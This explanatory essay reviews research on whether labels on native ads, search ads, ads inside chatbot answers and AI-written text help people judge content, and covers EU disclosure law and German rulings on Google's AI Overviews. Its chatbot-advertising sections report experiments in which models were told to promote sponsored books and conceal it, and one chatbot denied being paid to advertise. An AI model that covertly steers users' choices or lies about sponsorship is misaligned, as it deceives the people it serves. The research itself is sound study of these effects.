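For well over a decade, advertising researchers have been testing small labels on native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it. For example, a bank pays for an article about mobile banking, and a news website publishes it in the same typeface and layout as its own stories, with the words "partner content" near the headline.

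An AI answer box is easy to misread for the same reason. It appears where people are used to finding text by people, and often only a few small words show where it came from. The motives differ, though. An advertiser has a reason to leave out whatever might put buyers off, so someone who recognises an ad knows which claims to doubt. A model's answer about a child's head injury may be accurate, and nobody may gain from what the parent decides. A parent who learns that a model wrote it knows that an error is possible, but not which way the error would lean. Research on ads is therefore a good guide to whether people notice and understand labels, but a poorer guide to how much they should doubt the text afterwards.

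The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US rules on disguised ads, treats an ad as deceptive if its format is likely to mislead reasonable people about the fact that it's an ad. This applies even if every claim in the ad is true, because knowing that something is an ad is likely to affect how much weight people give it and whether they read it at all (FTC, 2015). If an ad needs a label, the label must be clear and prominent. In a guide for businesses, FTC staff count a label as effective only if people "notice, process, and understand" it. They recommend words such as "Ad" and "Paid Advertisement" and advise against "Promoted". They also warn that readers may take "Presented by" to mean that a company paid for an article but had no influence on it.

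### How many people recognise a labelled ad?

People often fail to recognise native ads. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn showed people 16 native ads, 5 ordinary ads and 8 pieces of news or editorial content. On average, 37% of people thought the native ads were paid content, compared with 81% for the ordinary ads. Modest changes to the labels raised recognition, but not to the level of ordinary ads. If people mistook unpaid articles for ads at the same rate in both comparisons, their discernment (d') was about 1.2 higher for ordinary ads than for native ones. That gap is larger than the discernment of the two invented readers in the first section.

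Recognition was much lower when Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, asked people about a single article without hinting that it might be an ad. In early 2017, they recruited a representative sample of 800 US adults. Most of them read a 515-word Bank of America-sponsored article about Americans' use of smartphones for banking, on a page from Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. After an unrelated task, participants said whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where.

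Only 9% of those who saw the sponsored article identified it as advertising. Clearer and more visible labels helped, but recognition stayed low with every label.

| Feature of the label | Recognised the article as advertising |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
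| No sponsor's logo | 6.6% |
| Sponsor's logo beside the label | 10.5% (difference could be chance) |

The 9% figure probably understates how many people understood what they were reading. Over 40% of those who saw the sponsored article said the page contained advertising, but most of them didn't mean the article. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some participants may have thought the question referred only to banner ads. Others may have noticed the label and forgotten it during the unrelated task, as students did in the memory experiments described earlier.

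A more direct question gives a less alarming result. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a blog article labelled "sponsored content", and only 27% thought that a reporter or editor had written it, according to Sahni and Nair's *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2016). The gap between that figure and the 91% who missed the bank's article is partly due to the wording of the question, so recognition rates are hard to compare across studies. Amazeen writes in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that studies of news sites typically find that fewer than one reader in four can identify a native ad.

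The same problem arises in web search, even though search ads are common and most searchers know they exist. In December 2013, Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people chosen to represent Germany's internet users (*An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, 2017). Participants saw five screenshots of Google results pages and marked either all the ads or all the unpaid results.

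On a page about taxes, 35% of participants marked every ad and nothing else, while 18% mistook at least one unpaid result for an ad. On a page for someone buying glasses, 27.6% mistook at least one ad for an unpaid result. Only 1.3% got all five pages right, but that standard is harsh because one mistake on any page counts as failure, and one page included shopping results that looked like ads but were unpaid at the time. The share who mistook an ad for an unpaid result is more informative, because that mistake could lead people to give an ad the trust they normally give Google's ranking.

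Over 90% of people rated their own search skills as good or very good, but these ratings did not predict who marked most of the pages correctly. People who had said that ads and unpaid results could be told apart did better, though many still made mistakes. On the tax page, 47% of them marked everything correctly, compared with 25% of those who had said that ads and unpaid results couldn't be told apart.

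These results are old, and Google has since changed its ad labels and dropped the ads on the right-hand side of the page. The screenshots had no AI answer boxes. But the comparison is useful because the ads had been on Google's pages for years, so the failures didn't come from an unfamiliar format. Familiarity alone may not be enough to make people notice AI answers either.

### From seeing a label to doubting the text

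Advertising researchers often explain these failures with the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. According to this model, people can defend themselves against an attempt to persuade them only after they recognise it. For a labelled ad, the reader has to notice the label, understand that it means somebody paid for the text, and then use that knowledge when judging the claims. A reader who thinks "partner content" means a joint project between two newspapers has noticed the label but doesn't understand that the text is an ad.

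Wojdynski and Evans measured the first two steps in two experiments described in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the first experiment, 242 people read news pages that included a native ad quoting an executive from an invented company. Only 17 of them (7%) identified it as advertising. People were seven times as likely to identify it when the label included "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by".

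In the second experiment, which used eye tracking, 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% of readers overall identified the article as advertising. If the three groups were equally large, about 63% of readers looked at the label. So even if everyone who identified the ad had looked at the label, nearly three-quarters of those who looked didn't realise they were reading an ad, or didn't say so.

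The position where readers are most likely to notice a label may not be the one where it most affects what they believe. By the time readers reach a label in the middle of an article, they have taken in half of its claims, and the retraction experiment by Hey and colleagues suggests that this may be too late to affect belief in them. FTC staff recommend putting the label immediately in front of or above the headline, and warn that people will probably miss one far above it. An answer box is much shorter than an article, so a label right beside its first sentence might be noticed and also come early enough to affect belief.

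Wording matters at the second step. "AI" is a more familiar term than "brand voice", and the German readers in the nutrition experiment named their source several times as often as the Americans recognised the bank's ad. But people may mistake an "AI Overview" for a summary of the top results. Readers of ads make a similar mistake when they think the sponsor of a "sponsored" article paid for it but did not shape what it says.

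In the third step, discounting the text, readers often think less of the publisher. People who recognised the bank's article as an ad rated the website's credibility at 3.93 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite other studies in which people who recognised a native ad thought less of the message itself or were less willing to share it.

These comparisons don't prove that recognising an ad causes the distrust, because the people who recognised the bank's article as an ad were younger and better educated than the rest. They also felt warmer towards journalism, scoring 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 51 for the rest. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that spotting fake journalism makes people appreciate real journalism, but people who already valued journalism may have read the page more carefully.

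### Why behaviour can tell a different story

Sahni and Nair found little sign that failing to recognise labelled ads leads many people to make choices they would otherwise avoid. They tested this directly with Zomato, a restaurant search company, in an experiment that ran for about six weeks in 2014 on its Android app, which had not shown ads before. The experiment included 265,975 users, mostly in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East, and 622 restaurants.

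The researchers randomly assigned users to see no ads, ads with no label, or ads with one of four labels, and recorded how often people called the advertised restaurant through the app. They reasoned that if people overlooked or misunderstood the usual labels, they would respond to labelled ads as they did to unlabelled ones. If people understood the labels, they would respond as they did to ads with an orange border that was hard to miss.

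| What users saw | Calls to the advertised restaurant per 100,000 users |
|---|---|
| No ad | 30 |
| Ad with no label | 31 |
| Ad labelled "Ad" | 68 |
| Ad labelled "Sponsored" | 52 |
| Ad labelled "Ad", with orange border | 47 |
| Ad labelled "Sponsored", with orange border | 58 |

People called about twice as often when the ad had an ordinary label as when it had none, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The border made no clear further difference. Unlabelled ads brought in almost no extra calls, although they brought more visits to the restaurants' pages. If disguise made the ads work, unlabelled ads should have brought in more calls than labelled ones.

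Sahni and Nair suggest that diners find it useful to know that a restaurant advertises, perhaps because they take it as a sign of confidence in its food. A summary of the research by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2016) reports that disclosure made a restaurant more appealing. Most of the extra calls came from people who had seen the ad but later reached the restaurant through its ordinary listing. People who clicked on an ad were more likely than others to go on to look at other restaurants (about 85%, against 73%), so the click rarely settled the choice.

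The evidence that the usual labels were good enough is weaker than the large sample suggests. Calls were so rare that each group of roughly 44,000 users probably made only a few dozen. The data are consistent with the border cutting calls by as much as 44% or raising them by as much as 13%, compared with ordinary labels. Missing labels may also have affected people's choices. Without them, calls shifted towards restaurants with lower ratings, though chance could explain the overall change in the pattern of calls (p = 0.07).

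Still, the experiment measured whether knowing about the ad would change what people do, which recognition tests do not measure. Orhun (2016), who discussed the study at a conference organised with the FTC, quoted the agency's test of harm, which is whether consumers are "likely to have chosen differently but for the deception". A diner who mistakes a paid listing for an ordinary one, reads the menu and the reviews, and then calls would fail a recognition test but might have made the same choice had they known it was an ad.

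The results can also differ because a label may attract some people and put off others. A diner may be reassured that a restaurant was willing to pay for an ad, while a reader may doubt an article about banking because someone paid for it. If both reactions occur in the same group, they partly cancel out in the average, even though individuals are using the label. Recognition tests, unlike choices in an app, also depend on memory and on how researchers word the question.

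The setting matters too. Zomato's ads were relevant to what people were looking for, and users could check a restaurant's menu, photos and ratings on the next screen. Sahni and Nair caution that people may react differently to sponsored articles on news sites. A parent reading about concussion is in a worse position than someone choosing a restaurant, because a single piece of medical advice doesn't come with ratings to check.

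Clearer labels have reduced clicks on search ads. In an experiment by Edelman and Gilchrist, described by Sahni and Nair, 723 people searched the web in a browser window that replaced the label "Sponsored links" with other words for some of them. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about 25% fewer ads than those who saw the other labels, and more accurately reported how many ads they had clicked on. Presumably, some people who saw the vaguer labels clicked on ads they would have skipped if they had recognised them as ads.

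### Ads inside a chatbot's answer

People can skip a search ad because it is a separate item, but a chatbot can put an ad in the same sentence as the answer and adjust what it writes to each user. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built such a chatbot in *GenAI Advertising*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. It guessed each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its replies.

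The researchers recruited 179 people, telling them only that they would be judging the chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. About a third used a chatbot with no ads, a third used one with unlabelled ads, and the rest used one that put a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of any reply containing an ad. Conversations contained about eight ads on average.

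Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". Another assumed that it mentioned LinkedIn and Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references and trusted the reply more because of them. People could easily make the same mistake with AI answer boxes, where links are supposed to be sources.

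People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used it with no ads. Labelling the ads lowered these ratings, even though about half of the people shown the label said afterwards that they hadn't noticed it. Only about four people clicked on the label, while roughly 18 asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. When the researchers asked about the idea of ads in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative.

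Each group had only about 30 people per model, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, which probably made the ads easier to spot than rarer ones would be. The ratings don't show whether the ads changed what people bought.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices instead. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

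Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The researchers scored each person by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first, no labels | 22.4% | 2.9% |
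| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same chatbot, plus "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page had almost no effect. The chatbot that promoted books changed the choices of roughly four in ten people. The chatbot with neutral descriptions had results close to the search page's, so conversation alone had little effect. The five models were about equally persuasive.

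The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels and an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products. That is about a seventh of the gap between the persuasive chatbot and the search page, and chance could explain it. The true drop could be as large as about 12 points, but that would still leave about 49% choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also imperfect because the group with labels took part in February 2026, at least two weeks after the group without them.

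Labels raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still low for people who had seen the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have registered the label without applying it to the chatbot's arguments. The end of the experiment gives this some support. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could change their minds after the researchers explained the promotion. The share keeping the book fell by about five points both in the group without labels and in the group that had seen labels and a warning from the start. If the labels had already told people everything the explanation did, people in the second group should have had less reason to change their minds.

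This also shows that comparing people's behaviour with and without a clear label can test for deception only if those who see the label understand what is going on. In their study of restaurant ads, Sahni and Nair reasoned that if people behave much the same either way, the missing label hasn't deceived them. By that reasoning, the unlabelled chatbot in the book experiment didn't deceive people, since adding labels hardly changed what they chose. But most of the readers who saw the labels apparently didn't understand what was going on. Nobody measured how many of Zomato's users understood the orange border.

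In the book experiment, the books were cheap, the sponsored ones weren't worse than the others, and participants who chose them were about as willing to keep their book as other participants were. Choosing a sponsored book was therefore not an error in the way that believing a false medical claim is. People accepted the chatbot's recommendations much more often when it argued for them, but the experiment can't show whether the label helped anyone tell good recommendations from bad ones. It also covered only one visit, and people might become warier after several.

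The "Sponsored" label may have done little because much of the persuasion happened elsewhere in the text. The chatbot used about 67 more words to describe sponsored books than the others, and it added caveats to the unsponsored ones much more often. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. But if they did, a label next to one book gave readers no reason to doubt the lukewarm description of another.

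## Does telling people that a model wrote the answer improve their judgment?

Experiments on AI labels usually measure whether people trust labelled text less, and often they do. But a label improves judgment only if it raises discernment (d') by lowering belief in wrong answers more than belief in right ones. People often overlook labels, which weakens any effect, and even a label that everybody reads has limits.

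Suppose again that models are wrong 10% of the time and people 4%, and that half of 100 answers come from each. A reader who accepts every answer labeled as a person's and rejects every answer labeled as a model's accepts 48 of the 93 right answers and 2 of the 7 wrong ones. That gives a d' of about 0.6, even if the reader knows nothing about the subject. But the reader rejects 45 right answers to avoid accepting 5 wrong ones, which makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. If models and people were wrong equally often, the same habit would give a d' of 0.

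It is harder for a label to improve readers' judgment of AI answer boxes, because every box carries the same label, whether its answer is right or wrong. The label can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it changes what they do, for example by making them look harder for mistakes.

### Labels on text

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on 3,861 British adults, an unusually good sample because a polling company had recruited them at randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024, the participants read a news article, laid out like a BBC page, about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

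The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy but had no clear effect on their support for it or on their general worry about misinformation online. The effect was about the same whether the article argued for the policy or gave both sides.

Some participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Wang and colleagues expected the explanation to strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but it weakened the effect. Perhaps learning that news sites use AI made the label less alarming, or made participants suspect the unlabelled article too. The experiment didn't compare true articles with false ones, so it doesn't show whether the label helps people reject false ones.

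In the puzzle experiment by Fabio and colleagues, 103 participants each judged 30 answers. Ten were right answers to tricky puzzles, ten were tempting wrong answers, and ten were right answers to easy sums such as 3 apples plus 4 apples. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves and randomly tagged half "ChatGPT" and half "Computer".

| | Tagged "ChatGPT" | Tagged "Computer" |
|---|---|---|
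| All answers accepted | 68.0% | 63.4% |
| Easy sums accepted (all right) | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| Right puzzle answers accepted | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| Wrong puzzle answers accepted | 54.2% | 50.3% |
| Discernment on the puzzles (d') | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Acceptance threshold on the puzzles (c) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

People accepted more answers labelled as ChatGPT's, and the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The gap was clearest for the easy sums, where the label made people more likely to accept correct answers. On the puzzles, the ChatGPT label raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about four points each, though both increases could be due to chance. Discernment was practically identical under the two labels, and so close to zero that a label could hardly have reduced it.

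The sample was small and young, and nearly half were university students. Each person judged only five answers of each kind under each label, and the difference in d' could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.18 and 0.16. The experiment compared one machine's name with another's and had no condition without a label, so it can't show what happens when people learn that a machine was involved.

In a pretest, another 35 people judged the same problems with no source attached, to check that the two sets of puzzles were equally hard. They accepted every easy sum and rejected about 63% of the wrong puzzle answers, while the people who saw tags rejected 46% to 50%. Both groups accepted about half of the right puzzle answers. Naming any machine as the source may therefore have made people less critical, but the 35 were not randomly assigned to the pretest and may have been better at puzzles.

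ChatGPT's name raised acceptance in this experiment but lowered perceived accuracy in the British survey, though the tasks and comparisons differed. People may expect a well-known AI to be good at sums, and "Computer" is an odder comparison for it than an unnamed journalist. Fabio and colleagues also cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. None of these results shows a label helping people tell correct information from incorrect information.

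### When a missing label looks like approval

Labels also affect the items that don't carry them. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues described the implied truth effect, in which unlabelled items seem more credible when other items carry a warning. If a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. Mitrevska and colleagues note that the effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

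Trusting unlabelled items somewhat more is reasonable when the labels mark falsehoods. If 20 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 10 of those 20, only 10 of the remaining 90 are false. AI labels may not justify that extra trust. If half of 100 posts have AI images, half have photographs, and a fifth of each half make false claims, then labelling every AI image still leaves a fifth of the unlabelled posts false. The labels give readers no reason to believe those posts more readily.

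Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found roughly this mistake. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 imitation social media posts, each with a caption and a picture, and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the pictures were AI-generated and half were photographs, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. The last group also saw labels, but a third of the images were wrongly labeled or wrongly left unlabeled.

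| Picture and claim | Example of a claim | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | Lower (an improvement) |
| AI image, true claim | Lady Gaga will appear in a television series | Lower (a new mistake) |
| Photograph, false claim | Someone saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Higher (a new mistake) |
| Photograph, true claim | Someone tried to save ballots from arson | No clear change |

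Sensitivity (d') was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is tiny and barely significant (p = 0.046), so the safest conclusion is that the labels didn't help. The overall acceptance threshold hardly changed because people became more doubtful of labelled posts and less doubtful of the others. An average trust score probably would not have shown most of this.

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people seem to have read the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the picture. They did so even when a third of the labels were wrong. The researchers had thought labels might make people examine every post more carefully, or at least the labelled ones, but this did not happen. Many people also distrusted the labelling without cause: 67.3% of those who saw only correct labels said they had noticed AI images without one. Even so, about three-quarters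 of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

The instructions may have encouraged the mistake, because they described the task as finding posts with false claims. The label also could not help participants judge whether a claim was true, because half the claims were true for both AI images and photographs. Relying on the label would work better on real platforms than in this study if AI images accompany false claims more often than photographs do there. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images, which suggests that such posts are uncommon, at least among those that fact-checkers examine.

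The result may not carry over fully to text. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found that unlabelled headlines gained no credibility. There are still plausible reasons to expect a gain in search. Some boxes lost the words "AI Overview" in October 2026, and someone who has learned to look for those words will probably think a person wrote a box without them. Google also doesn't label the ordinary results that a model wrote.

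Labelling is also patchy on social media. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded content that carried standard technical signals of its AI origin, and only 61% of it received a label. Of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts had identified, 33% had a label.

The invented example shows how such gaps affect the decision to check. If 61% of the model-written answers carry a label, about 28% of the unlabelled answers come from a model, and 5.7% of the unlabelled answers are wrong. A reader should then check an unlabelled answer when a mistake would be more than 17.6 times as bad as the trouble of checking, compared with 14.3 times if there were no labels. A reader who assumes that every unlabelled answer comes from a person will check only when a mistake would be more than 25 times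 as bad. Partial labelling therefore makes unlabelled answers a little safer, but readers may think the improvement is much larger than it is.

### Cues about the particular answer

A cue that differs between answers can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which a label of origin can't do. Take 100 answers by a model, 10 of them wrong, and suppose that software marks 20 as doubtful, including 7 of the wrong ones. Checking only the marked answers finds 7 errors in 20 checks, while checking everything finds 10 errors in 100. Someone with no knowledge of the subject who rejected the marked answers and accepted the rest would accept 77 of the 90 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, a d' of about 1.6. If the marks fell at random, the same person would reject about 18 right answers and have a d' of 0. The benefit depends on how well the marks match the errors, which readers can rarely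 see for themselves.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested several such cues on 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read the answers Google's AI Overviews gave to nine searches, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

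One group saw the same information as ordinary search results and believed AI had not produced it. On average, people trusted the information less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had written it. The finding on sharing is firmer, because the drop in trust was the only result whose statistical significance changed under a stricter test. Graduates, people who had worked in technology, frequent users of AI and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than others did.

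Other groups saw the AI answer with something added.

| Addition to the AI answer | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| References with links | Higher, equally for valid links and for invented or broken ones |
| Orange marks on passages where the model's confidence was low | Lower |
| Orange marks as above, plus green marks where confidence was high | Lower, but by less |
| A note that few users found the answer helpful | Lower than with a note that most did |
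| Google's explanation of how AI search works | No clear change on average |

The links raised trust in the answer even when the links couldn't support it. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the page than people who saw the plain AI answer, so the extra trust didn't come from ignoring the links. Links raised trust most among people with less education or no background in technology. The increase was clear for the searches about AI and jobs, police oversight and inflation, but not for the other six, including the one about vaccines.

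Readers make a mistake when they trust an answer more because of a bad link. A working link is a reason for trust because readers can use it to confirm the answer, which they can't do with a broken or invented one. But trusting the same text equally with good and bad links isn't an error in itself, because a bad link doesn't make the answer wrong. Li and Aral kept the text the same, and in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, a health answer's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it.

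Li and Aral conclude that marks of the model's confidence lower trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design supports a narrower claim, because one version had only orange marks and the other had both orange and green, but none had only green. Green marks seem to have reduced the effect of orange ones, and they might raise trust if they appeared alone. Seeing any orange may also have reminded readers that the model could be wrong anywhere in the text.

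Lower trust could be a good result here if the orange marks fall on weak passages, which readers ought to doubt. The experiment collected ratings of whole answers and didn't vary whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the marks made anyone better at judging them. Spatharioti and colleagues did measure decisions, and more people chose the right car when they saw similar marks. A company that judged its design only by users' trust would drop the marks, even though they might reduce users' mistakes.

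The other two cues have a similar weakness. Li and Aral randomly chose the percentage of users said to have found an answer helpful, and that number still influenced people. The explanation, which came from Google, raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it says that the company relies on high-quality web results to reduce errors. Telling people more about the model can therefore make those who know least about it more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

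### The cost of admitting it

A label also affects whoever applies it. Schilke and Reimann measured a penalty for admitting AI use in the 13 experiments mentioned earlier. According to LeeYouk, the penalty appeared whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Requiring everyone to disclose may spread the penalty more fairly, but this evidence suggests it doesn't remove it.

People who don't disclose that they used a model avoid the penalty, and if the implied truth effect applies, their work also looks better because other people's work has labels. This advantage grows as readers rely more on labels. It shrinks if readers are likely to find out, but that risk is often small because most readers can't recognise a model's writing. The people most likely to disclose are those who value honesty or have no choice, and readers will trust their work less than similar work by people who didn't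 disclose.

One creator of finance posts told LeeYouk that they had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would see an AI label, assume that AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. LeeYouk interviewed only six people for that part of the work, but similar complaints have changed Meta's policy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that after users objected that its "Made with AI" label had wrongly marked their images, Meta hurriedly replaced it with "AI info", which annoys fewer people but is less informative.

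Detailed disclosure of AI use can help readers but lose the publisher subscriptions. LeeYouk describes an experiment in which news articles carried detailed notes about how the newsroom had used AI, who had overseen it and who was accountable. Readers checked sources more often, as a good disclosure should encourage them to do. But they also reported less trust and took out fewer subscriptions, although people say they prefer detailed notes. This gives publishers a financial reason to write shorter notes.

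Google is in a similar position with answer boxes, since it decides how large the label is and what appears beside it. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can test these designs on real searches, and they doubt the companies would publish the results.

Marking human work would change the incentive, because the people applying the mark would benefit from it. YouTube already labels some videos "Captured with a camera", based on signed data from the recording device. No comparable device can certify that a person wrote a paragraph, since anyone can retype a model's text.

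### What European law requires

In the European Union, silence is now sometimes illegal. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains its transparency duties, and these have applied since 2 August 2026. A law that took effect a few days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but left that date in place, as the law firm Cobalt explains. Another law firm, Reed Smith, summarises who has to disclose what. Leaving aside a rule about systems that read emotions or sort people by their bodies, there are three duties:

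- Companies that provide AI systems for people to interact with must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI.
- Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it.
- Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest, must disclose it.

Generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to label content from before August.

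The exceptions are broad. A company needn't tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Standard editing tools needn't mark their output, and the rules are lighter for works that are clearly artistic or satirical. Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Article 50 doesn't mention search summaries, so whether it covers them depends on how its general terms apply. The duty to mark generated text fits AI Overviews best, but software, not searchers, reads those marks. The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI was written with chatbots in mind, and it is less clear that it covers someone who gets an unrequested summary with their search results. The duty to disclose that published text on matters of public interest is AI-generated would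 suit an Overview about vaccines better than one about an actor's age. Google couldn't easily use that duty's exception for human review, since nobody reviews each Overview, but it could argue that text generated for a single searcher isn't published.

Even the strictest reading would only require Google to label the answer as written by a model. Google would not have to show which sentences had low model confidence, or make sure that the cited pages support the answer.

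### Can a company leave the checking to its readers?

A German court has taken a different approach to that last problem. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction against Google over false statements in its AI Overviews. People who searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam got an Overview that confirmed the suspicion. It described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as trapping people in subscriptions, and gave advice on how to get out of them. The model had mixed the publisher up with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

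The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. Eight days later the Overview was much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. It therefore denied Google the protection that search engines have for ordinary results. Google had argued that sensible users can see from the links that the text rests on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI without checking. The judges answered that whoever makes a statement is still responsible for it, even if readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that people read without buying the paper. An Overview is complete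 in itself, and the court found no hint in the Overviews that they might be unreliable, so readers normally have no reason to check them.

The court added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if everyone knew they had to check the answers against every link. That goes a little far, because an answer that is usually right still saves time when a mistake would do little harm. But Google can't easily promote the answers as a way to save effort and also defend itself by relying on readers to check them.

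Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal. Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries and declined to treat the summaries as Google's own commercial statements, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The judges thought users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites.

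The Munich and Berlin courts disagree partly about what readers believe, and experiments could settle that part. Readers rarely click on cited sources, which fits the Munich court's picture of a reader who stops at the answer. But the Berlin court's point was about whose answer readers think it is, and click rates don't measure that.

The Munich ruling protects businesses that a model describes falsely. The publisher won because the Overviews violated its rights as a company, so a parent who followed wrong advice about a head injury would need a different legal claim. The court also left open whether Google has to examine an answer before somebody complains about it. That question matters for readers because, unlike a company that finds itself accused of fraud, they won't complain about an error they don't notice.
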